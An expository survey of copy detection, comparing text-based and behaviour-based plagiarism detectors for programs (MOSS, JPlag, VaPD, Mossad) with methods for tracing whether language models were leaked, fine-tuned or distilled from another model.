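# Comparing behaviour to detect copying, from plagiarised software to distilled and stolen AI models

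## What it means to copy a program or a model

Copy detection means deciding whether someone made one program or AI model from another. Universities check programming assignments for copying, and software companies check rivals' products. AI developers now check language models, the systems behind chatbots. One recent dispute is over whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 got some of its abilities from Anthropic's Claude.

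Copying is hard to detect because copiers usually change the copy. Software tools first compared the text of programs, and later compared what programs do when they run, because a copier can change much of the text without changing the program's behaviour. Whether comparing behaviour also works for AI models depends on what copying means in each case, and copying can mean more things for a model than for a program.

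### Programs and their disguises

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java, and a compiler translates it into instructions a machine can execute. To do this, the compiler breaks the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful units. The line "total = total + 1" has five tokens. Comments and spacing are lost in translation, and companies usually sell only the translated program, so an investigator often has to start without the suspect's source code. Jhi, Jia and colleagues point out in *Program Characterization Using Runtime Values and Its Application to Software Plagiarism Detection* that a plaintiff typically cannot get the suspect's source code until there is strong evidence of theft.

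*Design and Evaluation of Birthmarks for Detecting Theft of Java Programs*, by Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues, lets the user decide how much a program may differ from the original and still count as a copy. A copy might be an exact duplicate, for example, or a duplicate with every name changed or every comment deleted. The paper holds that any copy returns the same results as the original for the same inputs. But two programs can do this without one being a copy of the other. Myles and Collberg (2004), in *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks*, give the example of a function written once as a loop and once recursively, so that it calls itself. Both versions return the same numbers, though the programmers may never have seen each other's work.

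A disguise is any change that hides copying while keeping the copy useful. Disguising a program is usually called obfuscation. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, defines it as a change after which the program still finishes and produces the same output whenever the original finishes without an error. The disguised program may run more slowly or use more memory, and it may create extra files so long as the user does not notice them.

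Some disguises change only the layout, such as names and formatting. Others rearrange the data or the flow of control. Control-flow flattening, for instance, can put two consecutive statements into a loop with a counter. When the counter is 1, the loop runs the first statement and raises the counter to 2; when it is 2, the loop runs the second statement and stops. The program does the same work in the same order, but a diagram of it looks nothing like the old one. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the copier knows in advance but an analyst cannot easily work out. The copier can use it to guard code that never runs. These changes take little effort because tools make them automatically. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) describes applying flattening, opaque predicates and re-encoded arithmetic and branches to 170 small programs, which produced 680 disguised variants.

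### What there is to copy in a model

The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and often public. The expensive part is the weights, which are the numbers, commonly billions of them, that training has adjusted. A model works on tokens too, but here a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

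p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = softmax(W hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is a list of numbers that the layers of the network computed from the preceding text. Intermediate results such as hᵢ are called activations. W and b are further weights, which turn that list into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The software around the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The same prompt can produce different answers when tokens are drawn at random.

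Training starts from random weights, the initialisation, and changes them in many small steps so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each to train its Llama 3 model, according to Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Adapting a finished model takes orders of magnitude less computing, so there is an obvious incentive to start from someone else's. The common ways of doing so are these:

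- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of data.
- Quantization stores each weight with less precision, so that the model needs less memory.
- Pruning removes weights, units or whole layers.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *AttnDiff* (2026) lists a real example, Evollm-jp-7b, whose parents are Shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7b-1.1 and Abel-7b-002.

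None of these operations counts as obfuscation in the software sense, because all of them can change the model's answers, and fine-tuning is usually meant to. The assumption that a copy behaves like its original is safe for programs but only roughly true for models. A detector therefore has to allow for some change in the answers, by an amount that isn't known beforehand.

A model can also be disguised without changing its behaviour at all. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one such disguise for a common type of layer, which computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)) from an input x. G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit of the layer consists of one row of G, the same row of U and the matching column of D. If a copier shuffles the rows of G and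 U and the columns of D in the same way, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The model's answers stay the same, but the two files have little in common when compared number by number.

### Three ways a suspect can relate to its source

The source model is the one that someone may have copied, and the suspect model is the one being tested. In the simplest case, the two have the same weights because someone has taken the source model's file and is running it, perhaps under a new name. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Xu and colleagues recount that the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner.

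The suspect may instead be a derived model, which someone makes by fine-tuning, pruning, quantizing or merging the source's weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed with their tests that Miqu is also a derived model, based on Meta's Llama 2-70B. Besides leaks, *SELF* (2025) lists open release and commercial licensing as ways to get the weights. In those cases, the wrongdoing is breaking the licence or hiding the origin. For example, the team behind a 2024 model called Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had built it on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution.

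Most derivation is open and allowed, but it is poorly documented. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. An earlier survey it cites found that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parentage.

The remaining relation is distillation, in which the suspect's maker trains it on the source's outputs without copying any of the source's weights. The source is called the teacher and the suspect the student. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that a model can be distilled even if its owner offers it only as an online service, and that Anthropic has publicly alleged distillation of Claude through its commercial interface.

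The classic form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Suppose an image classifier, shown a photograph of a dog, computes scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the distribution flatter. With T = 4, the probabilities become roughly 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The student trains to match these "soft targets", and usually the correct labels too, using a weighted average of two error terms. The gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the method multiplies their error term by T² to keep the two terms in balance. The soft targets include the teacher's estimate that the photograph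 is more likely to show a wolf than a car, which the label "dog" leaves out. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes this extra content as relative information about all the classes, sometimes called dark knowledge.

Distillation from text alone needs less access than distillation from probabilities. The copier sends prompts to the teacher, collects the written answers and fine-tunes a student on the pairs. The student gets less information per example, because each answer shows only one token per position instead of the whole distribution, but text may be all that a chat service provides. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) simulates a copier who sees neither the teacher's weights nor its training data. The student trains three times on a set of only 1,000 examples, with 0 to 400 mathematics questions and the rest general instructions.

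A student often starts from the weights of a third model, so its weights come from one model and its training data from another. Whether it counts as "independent" of either depends on the definition. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random initialisations were separate, even if one is distilled from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, ask instead whether the suspect is statistically independent of the source's whole training run. By that definition a distilled student is not independent, whether or not a particular test can detect the connection. From here on, an independent work is a program or model whose makers did not copy the source by any of these routes, even if it does the same job.

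### Where to look, and two meanings of "behaviour"

Programs and models offer an investigator roughly parallel levels to compare.

| Level | Program | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The stored file | Text: source code or compiled instructions | Weights |
| Inside the run | Run-time behaviour: values computed, system calls made | Activations |
| Seen from outside | Input-output behaviour: results for given inputs | Input-output behaviour: answers, or next-token probabilities, for given prompts |

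The two fields use the word "behaviour" to mean different things. *Academic Source Code Plagiarism Detection by Measuring Program Behavioural Similarity* (Cheers, Lin and Smith, 2021) calls its detector behavioural because it analyses how a program executes. Nikolić and colleagues compare the behaviour of two language models by sending both the same prompts and comparing the next tokens they return. The success of behavioural detection in software is therefore not direct evidence that a model's answers will reveal copying. The closer counterpart of a program's run-time behaviour is a model's activations, which nobody can see through a chat window.

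Software researchers examined the internals of programs because the task itself largely determines a program's outputs. Every correct sorting program returns the same sorted list, so agreement between two of them is no evidence of copying. With a language model, many next words are acceptable after most openings, so the model's particular word choices could in principle identify models derived from it. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivatives. This is probably the most serious obstacle to using answers as evidence, since large developers draw on much the same public text.

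### Access, fingerprints and planted marks

The level an investigator can use depends on access. White-box testing requires the model's weights, which also give access to its activations. Black-box testing involves sending queries and reading the outputs, which may be full probabilities, a few of them, or only text. *SELF* assumes that a verifier gets temporary white-box access during a formal investigation, after the owner has flagged a suspect. Black-box evidence would then matter mostly earlier, when the owner is looking for grounds to request that access. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites comparisons in which white-box methods were clearly more reliable than black-box ones, and attributes the gap to the randomness and instability of outputs.

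A fingerprint is a property a model already has that can identify copies of it; the corresponding term for programs is birthmark. A planted mark is a signal that someone deliberately adds to a model or its outputs. The owner has to add it before release, so, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes, it cannot protect a model that has already been released.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Most call a planted mark a watermark, but Xu and colleagues report that many recent papers call some planted marks fingerprints. They use "fingerprinting" for both planted and unplanted marks, calling the first kind invasive and the second intrinsic. Older software research used the terms differently. Myles and Collberg cite an early author who called a planted mark a fingerprint and an accidental one a birthmark.

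### Two kinds of error, and how a test handles them

A detector can miss a copy, or it can make a false accusation by declaring an independent work a copy. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false accusation may set off a lawsuit or lead a company to withdraw and retrain a sound model, while a missed copy leaves a licence breach undetected or leaves in service a model that has inherited a security flaw from its parent. *AttnDiff* adds that wrong attributions could discourage legitimate open-source developers. A test that wrongly flagged one independent model in a thousand would produce close to 2,900 false accusations if someone ran it on all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face to find copies of a single source model.

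The standard way to control this error is a hypothesis test. The test uses a null hypothesis, a precise statement of the results expected from an innocent suspect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as suspicious as the one observed. The investigator picks a threshold in advance, such as 0.01, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. With that threshold, about one innocent suspect in a hundred will be wrongly flagged as a copy. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but misses more copies.

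Suppose, as an invented example, that unrelated models choose the same next token as the suspect on 30% of prompts, and that the source does so on 45 prompts out of 100. If each prompt were a separate draw with a 30% chance of agreement, 45 or more agreements would occur about once in a thousand tries, so the p-value is about 0.001. This means that a 30% rate of chance agreement explains the result badly, not that copying is 99.9% likely. If the source and the suspect had learned from the same web pages, their rate of agreement without copying might be 45%, and the test would have rejected a null hypothesis that was wrong for that pair from the start. Nikolić and colleagues therefore do not set a fixed percentage of agreement as proof. They compare the source with a set of control models, and they concede that similar training data could still mislead the test.

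A good detector therefore needs something more specific than similarity. For programs, Tamada and colleagues set two conditions on a birthmark f, where f(p) is whatever the method extracts from program p. First, if p′ is a disguised version of p, then f(p′) = f(p). Second, if q does the same job as p but was written independently, then f(q) ≠ f(p). They admit that the first condition is hard to meet perfectly because so many disguises are known, and that very small programs can break the second by coincidence. Variable names fail the first condition because anyone can change them, and the output of a sorting program fails the second because an independently written sorting program can produce the same output.

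Applied to models, the conditions require copying to leave a trace that survives disguise and does not appear in independently developed models. That trace may differ between a stolen file, a fine-tuned derivative and a distilled student, because the student never had the teacher's weights.

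## How MOSS and JPlag compare the text of programs

The most widely used tools for detecting copied programs compare source code, which teachers have because students submit it. MOSS, short for Measure Of Software Similarity, is a free web service that has run since 1997. JPlag is a similar tool from the University of Karlsruhe. Both take a batch of programs and list the pairs that share long stretches of code, but they use different methods to find those stretches.

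### Fingerprints in MOSS

MOSS first normalises each file by removing spacing and comments and replacing every variable name with the same symbol. It then uses a hash function to turn every run of k consecutive characters, called a k-gram, into a number, called a hash. Identical k-grams always get the same hash and different ones almost never do, so two files with a hash in common almost certainly share a run of k characters. A file has nearly as many k-grams as characters, and an index of all their hashes would be larger than the files themselves. MOSS therefore keeps only some of the hashes as the file's fingerprints.

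The difficulty is keeping the same hashes in both copies. Keeping every tenth hash fails, because one extra character at the top of a file shifts all the positions. Keeping the hashes that are divisible by some number avoids this but can leave long gaps. In *Winnowing* (2003), Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken tried it with the number 50 on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters in which no hash was kept. Their own method slides a window of w consecutive hashes along the file and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie.

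Their example is the song line "A do run run run, a do run run", which normalises to "adorunrunrunadorunrun". With k = 5, its 21 characters give 17 k-grams, shown here with a possible hash after each:

adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98, nrunr 50, runru 17, unrun 98, nruna 8, runad 88, unado 67, nador 39, adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98

With w = 4, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17), and its smallest hash, 17, becomes a fingerprint. The same 17 is also the smallest hash in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth window, (17, 98, 50, 17), has two 17s, and the one on the right becomes the second fingerprint. Later windows add 8, 39 and the last 17, so the line has five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39, 17. The phrase "adorunrun" occurs at the start and at the end, and both times the method kept the hash of the same k-gram, "runru".

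This result was guaranteed. A passage of t = w + k − 1 characters contains exactly w k-grams, enough to fill a window. The choice within a window depends only on the hashes in it, so two copies of the passage must produce the same fingerprint. In the example, the method always detects a shared passage of 8 characters and never reports one shorter than 5. The method also discards most of the hashes. Two neighbouring windows cover w + 1 hashes, and the second window adds a fingerprint only if the smallest of these is the first or the last. For random hashes this has probability 2/(w + 1), so a window of 100 keeps about 2% of the hashes.

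MOSS looks up each file's fingerprints in an index of the whole batch, counts how many each pair of files shares, and ranks the pairs by that number. Teachers can also submit the code they handed out with the assignment, so that MOSS ignores matches with it. In informal trials, Schleimer and colleagues found a fairly sharp lower limit on k for each type of document, below which obvious coincidences began to appear among the matches. They add that users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean two different k-grams with the same hash rather than a student wrongly suspected of copying.

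### Tiles in JPlag

JPlag translates a program into a sequence of tokens that are coarser than a compiler's. Each token records only the kind of thing the programmer wrote, such as a loop or a function call. The five lines below are an invented example that counts the characters in a file. The tokens follow the scheme that Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen described in 2002 in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*.

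| Line | Code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `int count = 0;` | variable, assign |
| 2 | `print("Reading");` | call |
| 3 | `while (read() != -1)` | call, loop start |
| 4 | `count++;` | assign, loop end |
| 5 | `print(label(count));` | call, call |

JPlag compares two token sequences by greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both and marks it as a tile, so that no later match can use those tokens again. It repeats this with the unmarked tokens until no common run reaches a minimum length M, which is 9 by default. If the tiles cover c tokens of each program, the similarity of programs A and B is

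sim(A, B) = 2c / (|A| + |B|), where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two sequences.

Suppose a student copies the five lines, renames `count` to `n`, adds a comment to each line and changes the spacing. The nine tokens stay the same, so one tile covers them all and the similarity is 100%. MOSS would also detect the copy despite these changes.

Suppose the student instead inserts the line `int spare = 0;` between lines 2 and 3. The program still does the same thing, but the longest run it shares with the original is now six tokens. This is below the minimum of nine, so JPlag discards the match and reports 0%. Swapping lines 1 and 2 has the same effect. With M = 3, JPlag would find tiles of six and three tokens in the version with the extra line and report 2 × 9 / (9 + 11) = 90%. But unrelated programs also share many runs of three tokens, so a lower M would produce more false accusations.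 MOSS has the same weakness, because each insertion breaks up the k − 1 k-grams that span the point where it is made.

Prechelt and colleagues asked volunteers to disguise 12 student programs, and most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on each. The volunteers renamed things 44 times and changed the formatting 48 times, with no effect. Rewriting a loop or a condition always broke the match at that spot, but few volunteers did it often enough to avoid detection. In a longer program, a copier has to make such changes nearly everywhere. With 50% similarity as the threshold, JPlag found 92% of the copied pairs for a game of about 260 lines and 73% for an exercise of about 43 lines, in which students multiplied permutations.

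The false positives also came from the short exercise. JPlag flagged 11 pairs of real submissions for it, and the researchers judged only four to be plagiarised. The other seven were about 0.4% of the honest pairs. At the same threshold, JPlag flagged no honest pairs on the three longer assignments. Short exercises leave students little room to write different programs, so a high score on one is weaker evidence of copying.

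### Mossad

Teachers assumed that disguising a program well enough takes as much skill as writing it. Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) showed in *Mossad* that a tool could disguise a program without any skill from the student. Mossad picks a random line, either from the program itself or from a file of about 30 common statements, and inserts it at a random place. It then compiles the old and new versions with a high level of optimisation. Optimising compilers delete statements that have no effect, so if the two compiled files are identical, the new line doesn't change what the program does and Mossad keeps it. Mossad then sends the result to MOSS and keeps inserting lines until the similarity score is low enough.

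The researchers set the target at 25% because the teachers they surveyed became suspicious at about 30% on average. They disguised 15 student programs from three assignments in C. No pair that included a disguised program scored above 24% on MOSS, while the 250 most similar pairs of student programs averaged 26%. A typical run of Mossad took a few minutes. Because its insertions are random, Mossad could also make 30 versions of one program. No two versions scored above 27% against each other, so a whole group of students could copy from one person.

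The method also worked on other detectors, though less well. When Mossad used JPlag's score as its target, one disguised program still scored 38%. Sherlock, a third detector, scored one of the programs at 61%. The reported averages are much lower, between 1% and 6%, but they seem to include comparisons with unrelated students' work, so they are weak evidence of how well the disguise hid the source.

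Thirty doctoral students training as teaching assistants had 20 minutes to grade ten programs, a mixture of real ones and ones disguised by a tool that scatters useless lines through the code. They rated the disguised programs about as readable as the others, and none reported anything suspicious. The output of an ordinary obfuscator was obviously scrambled, and MOSS still gave it a high similarity score about a quarter of the time.

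### Comparing structure instead of order

Devore-McDonald and Berger suggest using a compiler to counter Mossad. If a teacher compiles every submission with optimisation, the compiler removes the useless lines, and MOSS again finds the matches in the resulting assembly code. However, the compiler also adds standard passages that match between unrelated programs, and the teacher has to trace each match back to the source code by hand. The method is also hard to apply to languages such as Python, which programmers don't normally compile in advance.

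Another answer is to compare how statements depend on each other and ignore their order. Liu, Chen and colleagues had already built a detector that does this, GPLAG, in 2006. It builds a program dependence graph, with a node for each statement and an arrow between two statements when one uses a value the other computed or decides whether the other runs. It then looks for large parts of one program's graph inside the other's. In the five-line example, line 5 depends on lines 1 and 4, but lines 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. The useless variable adds a node that nothing else depends on. Devore-McDonald and Berger think that Mossad could defeat GPLAG by inserting unnecessary conditions and loops, but they could not get a copy of GPLAG to test this.

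JPlag's developers have since added a similar idea to token comparison. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) tests two defences. Before the comparison, token sequence normalisation works out which tokens depend on which, deletes those with no effect and puts the rest in a standard order. After the comparison, subsequence match merging joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap, whatever caused the gap. The table gives median similarities for one of the paper's six sets of programs, 626 student versions of tic-tac-toe. The first three rows compare disguised copies with their sources.

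| Pairs compared | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with inserted statements | 5.3% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 99.5% |
| Copies with automatic restructuring | 13.9% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Copies rewritten by GPT-4 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| Unrelated student programs | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

Normalisation almost completely undoes the insertions, at least in Java, because it reverses what the copier did. It does nothing against other disguises. Merging helps a little against every disguise, but it also makes unrelated programs look slightly more alike. Sağlam and Schmid call that increase negligible. It may well be, but false accusations come from the most similar honest pairs, not the median pair. They give no rate of false accusation because they consider any fixed threshold arbitrary.

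The defences also make Mossad slower and its output longer. On 20 small C++ programs, Mossad typically took 24 to 48 minutes to get below 25% on plain JPlag, and roughly doubled the length of the code. With both defences switched on, it took about two to three hours and made the programs more than four times as long, which a teacher would notice without any detector.

*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) deals with restructuring much as normalisation deals with insertions. The researchers' tool, Nocte, turns each program into a graph and rewrites it into a standard form with 14 transformations. For instance, it converts every "for" loop into a "while" loop and folds a variable that is used only once into the line that uses it. The copy and the original often end up the same. Nocte did significantly better than earlier defences against both restructuring and inserted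 code. But it can undo only the changes its transformations cover, and the researchers say that no current approach deals adequately with disguise by language models.

### Rewrites by language models

Language models are harder to defend against because they don't make the same kind of change each time. Sağlam and Schmid gave GPT-4 fifteen different prompts, from requests for minor changes to requests for a complete reimplementation. For tic-tac-toe, the middle half of the rewrites scored between 11% and 61% on plain JPlag. On one set of C++ homework, using the two defences together made copies slightly harder to detect, narrowing the gap between copies and unrelated programs from 9.9 to 7.5 percentage points. However, GPT-4 failed to produce a valid rewrite of three programs of more than 300 lines in over 50 attempts.

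Models have improved a great deal since then, and coding agents, which edit files, run tests and fix their own mistakes, can now rewrite whole projects. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, released a version rewritten with such an agent and switched to a more permissive licence. The old licence requires derived works to keep the same terms, and the library's original author objected that it still applied. The maintainer replied that JPlag had measured at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

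Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether such a score is evidence that code was written independently. They gave agents full access to six open-source Python projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines and asked for complete redesigns. No person edited the code. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of those also passed a set of tests comparing their outputs with the original's. Six scored below 5%. All of these rewrites count as copies here because the agents could see the originals.

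The same agent with the same prompt also got very different scores from one run to the next. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, and the choice of agent for less than 1%. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three runs with the same prompt produced scores both above and below 25%. Someone who wanted a low score could rerun the agent until they got one. A low score is therefore very weak evidence of independence, including in the chardet case. This does not show that the new chardet is a copy, and Moumoula and colleagues take no position on the dispute.

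They also looked for traces that survive a rewrite, such as the external libraries a program uses and its distinctive text and numbers. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's libraries, far more than unrelated projects had in common with it. The researchers then wrote their own versions of all six programs from a description and the tests, without the original at hand. Those versions shared about as much with the originals as the rewrites did. The task seems to determine many of these features, so they fail the second of Tamada and colleagues' conditions, that a birthmark should differ between independent programs that do the same job.

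Models can also make independent work look copied. When GPT-4 wrote tic-tac-toe programs from the assignment text alone, the median similarity between pairs of its programs was 20.6%, compared with 6.1% for pairs of students' programs. Two students who asked the same model could therefore wrongly appear to have copied from each other, even if they had never seen each other's code. Whether a teacher should treat their use of the model as plagiarism is debatable.

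### What text comparison is still good for

The tools are still useful because many copiers make only small changes, and comparing text takes so little computing time that a teacher can check every student. In 2002, JPlag took around six seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to read 99 programs of about 250 lines each and compare all 4,851 pairs. Comparing programs as they run, by contrast, requires working programs and suitable inputs.

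The results are also easy to check. MOSS and JPlag both show the matching passages in the original code, and JPlag puts the two programs side by side with corresponding lines in the same colour. A teacher can see whether a match is a standard way of opening a file or a long calculation with the same odd mistake in it. Sağlam and Schmid insist that a person should always make the final decision, and ranking the pairs reduces how many that person has to read. In their test with 50 programs generated by GPT-4, a teacher who read only the top 158 of 220,780 pairs would have seen 90% of the generated programs. The tools can also help in a commercial dispute once both sides' source code is available. Prechelt and colleagues mention a dispute between anonymous parties in which JPlag successfully identified the similar regions of two large systems.

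## How VaPD and BPlag compare running programs

MOSS and JPlag compare the text programmers wrote, so a copier who rewrites enough of it can defeat them. Other detectors compare what programs do when they run. Equal answers to the same inputs, the most obvious behaviour to compare, are poor evidence of copying.

### Equal answers from different calculations

Two programs could each add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One starts with a total of 0 and repeats two steps, `total = total + n` and `n = n - 1`, until n reaches 0. The other calculates n × (n + 1) / 2. Both return the same result for every positive whole number n, such as 15 for n = 5.

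However, they compute different numbers on the way to the answer. For n = 5, the loop computes 5, 4, 9, 3, 12, 2, 14, 1, 15 and 0, alternating between the total and n. The formula computes 6, 30 and 15, so the two lists share only the answer, 15.

Matching outputs therefore show that two programs do the same task, but not that one was copied, so Cheers and colleagues don't compare the outputs of student assignments. Different outputs don't rule out copying either, since a copier may have fixed a bug or added a feature.

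The intermediate values are more specific. They don't prove copying in a program this small, because two students who thought of the loop independently would produce the same ten numbers. But larger programs compute thousands of such values, and two programmers are unlikely to arrive at the same long list by chance.

### Birthmarks of a running program

Researchers now call Tamada and colleagues' two conditions on a birthmark resilience (surviving disguise) and credibility (differing between independent programs). No birthmark meets both perfectly, so detectors calculate a similarity score between 0 and 1. *Reviving Sequential Program Birthmarking for Multithreaded Software Plagiarism Detection* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual rule for interpreting the score, using a margin ε. A score above 1 − ε indicates a copy, a score below ε indicates independent work, and anything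 in between is inconclusive. Earlier studies typically set ε at 0.25, but Tian and colleagues found this choice quite arbitrary. They also consider a missed copy worse than a false accusation, because a birthmark only picks out suspects for further investigation. That is reasonable as long as someone investigates before accusing anyone.

Myles and Collberg's birthmark was the route a program takes through its own code. Opaque predicates hardly affect it, but control-flow flattening does, and so does loop unrolling, which writes out a loop's body several times. Tamada and colleagues recorded which Windows functions a program calls. A copier can avoid those calls by building the same functions into the program.

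In 2009, Xinran Wang and colleagues instead used system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over a network. Their detector draws a graph with a node for each call and an arrow wherever one call uses the result of another, as when a program reads from a file it has just opened. It then looks for the original program's graph inside the suspect's. Jhi and colleagues note that a copier can break up the arrows by inserting harmless calls between connected ones, and that the method can't identify programs that mostly calculate, because those make few system calls. The loop and the formula might each make only one, to print the answer.

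### How VaPD compares values

VaPD detects copying by comparing the numbers that programs compute. Jhi, Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2011 in *Value-Based Program Characterization and Its Application to Software Plagiarism Detection*, and a longer journal version followed. It works on compiled programs, so the owner of the original doesn't need the suspect program's source code.

VaPD runs both programs on the same input inside an emulator, a program that imitates a processor one instruction at a time. It marks the input and everything the program computes from it, a technique called taint analysis. Whenever an instruction calculates a value from marked data, such as by adding two numbers, VaPD adds the result to a list. It leaves out instructions that only move data. The main test program was JLex, which generates the part of a compiler that breaks text into tokens. Taint analysis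 reduced its list to fewer than 7,000 values, about 1/250 of the original length.

Many of the remaining values still appear only because of how a compiler translated the program. For example, one compiler turned the calculation (a + 1) × 11, with a = 1, into five instructions that gave 4, 5, 10, 11 and 22. Another compiler might compute 22 through different intermediate values, so VaPD keeps only the 22. It also compiles the original with five optimisation settings and keeps only the values that all five versions compute in the same order. Jhi and colleagues call the values that survive such changes "core values".

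VaPD applies these two filters only to the original program's list. In a disguised copy, an original value may appear as a short-lived intermediate result, and filtering the suspect's list could delete it. VaPD removes memory addresses from both lists because they can change between runs.

It then finds the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of values that occurs in both lists in the same order. Other values may come in between. If v_P is the original's list and v_S the suspect's, the similarity is

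sim(v_P, v_S) = |LCS(v_P, v_S)| / |v_P|, where the bars stand for the number of values.

Suppose a copier takes the loop, renames its variables and adds a useless line, `x = n * 7`, at the start of every round. The list for n = 5 now begins 35, 5, 4, 28, 9, 3. It still contains all ten original values in order, so the similarity is 10/10 = 1, ignoring the filters. The formula's list shares only the value 15 with the original, so its similarity is 1/10. Because VaPD divides by the length of the original's list, a copier can't lower the score by adding calculations.

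A single input might give a misleading result, so VaPD averages the scores over 10 or 20 inputs. Jhi and colleagues suggest 0.9 as a threshold.

### Tests of VaPD

The researchers first checked that core values exist. They tested gzip and bzip2, which compress files, and oggenc, which encodes audio. They compiled each program with two other compilers and disguised it with two tools, one of which flattened the program's control flow. At least 91% of the core values survived in every case. Unrelated programs shared between 0% and 11% of them.

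The main test used copies of JLex disguised with SandMark, a research tool that offers 39 disguises for Java programs. Five of these failed to produce a usable copy, which left 34. The test also included three heavily disguised copies. One combined eight changes to control flow, another combined seven changes to the data, and the third used the most aggressive settings of KlassMaster, a commercial tool.

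| Original | Compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| JLex | 34 copies with one SandMark disguise each | 1.0 in all 680 comparisons |
| JLex | Three heavily disguised copies | 1.0 |
| JLex | 19 other programs | 0.064 on average, 0.19 at most |
| Five XML parsers | Each other | 0.06 on average, 0.23 for the closest pair |
| gzip, bzip2 and oggenc | Nine other programs | 0 to 0.27, but 1.0 for gzip and zip |

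The XML parsers are the best test for false accusations because separate teams wrote them to do the same job, reading files in the XML data format. At a threshold of 0.9, VaPD would not have flagged any of them as copies.

The perfect score for gzip and zip was correct because both programs run code from zLib, a free compression library. The score had looked like a false positive until the researchers examined the code. The programs share this code, but it wasn't stolen from either one. A high score shows that programs share code, but someone still has to find out where the code came from and whether its licence allowed the use.

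These results are strong, but 34 disguised versions of one program are a narrow test. Jhi and colleagues had no real cases of theft to test VaPD on, so they could not estimate its error rates. They recommend using it to collect initial evidence rather than to prove plagiarism.

### Ways to evade VaPD

The LCS depends on order, so a copier could lower the score by swapping calculations that don't depend on each other. To counter this, the journal version draws an arrow from each value to the values calculated from it, then checks whether chains of arrows from the original also occur in the suspect. In the loop, the totals 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 form one such chain. A copier can't reorder them, because the program needs each total to calculate the next.

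Adding the arrows lowered the scores of unrelated programs by up to 24%. All 34 SandMark copies scored 1.0 with or without the arrows, so this test can't show how much the arrows help against deliberate reordering.

The researchers also compared three versions of GCC, a widely used compiler. Version 4.1.2 scored 0.92 against version 4.3.2. Version 3.4.6 scored only 0.68 against version 4.1.2, because GCC's developers had by then replaced the part that reads source code. Two versions of the same program can therefore score well below 0.9 after ordinary development, without any attempt at disguise.

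A copier can also try to evade detection by storing numbers in coded form. Jhi and colleagues show that simple codes often fail because the program has to decode a number before calculating with it, which reveals the original value. But some calculations work directly on coded numbers. In the loop, a copier could start the total at 100 instead of 0 and subtract 100 at the end. The running totals would then be 105, 109, 112, 114 and 115, and the similarity would fall from 1 to 0.5.

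Jhi and colleagues concede that VaPD can't recognise values in a residue number code, which represents each number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. They consider this code too burdensome for a copier to apply throughout a program, and they knew of no disguise tool that offered it. Lookup tables can also interrupt the taint analysis. If a program uses its input only to choose an entry from a table, VaPD may fail to mark that entry and so leave out the values computed from it.

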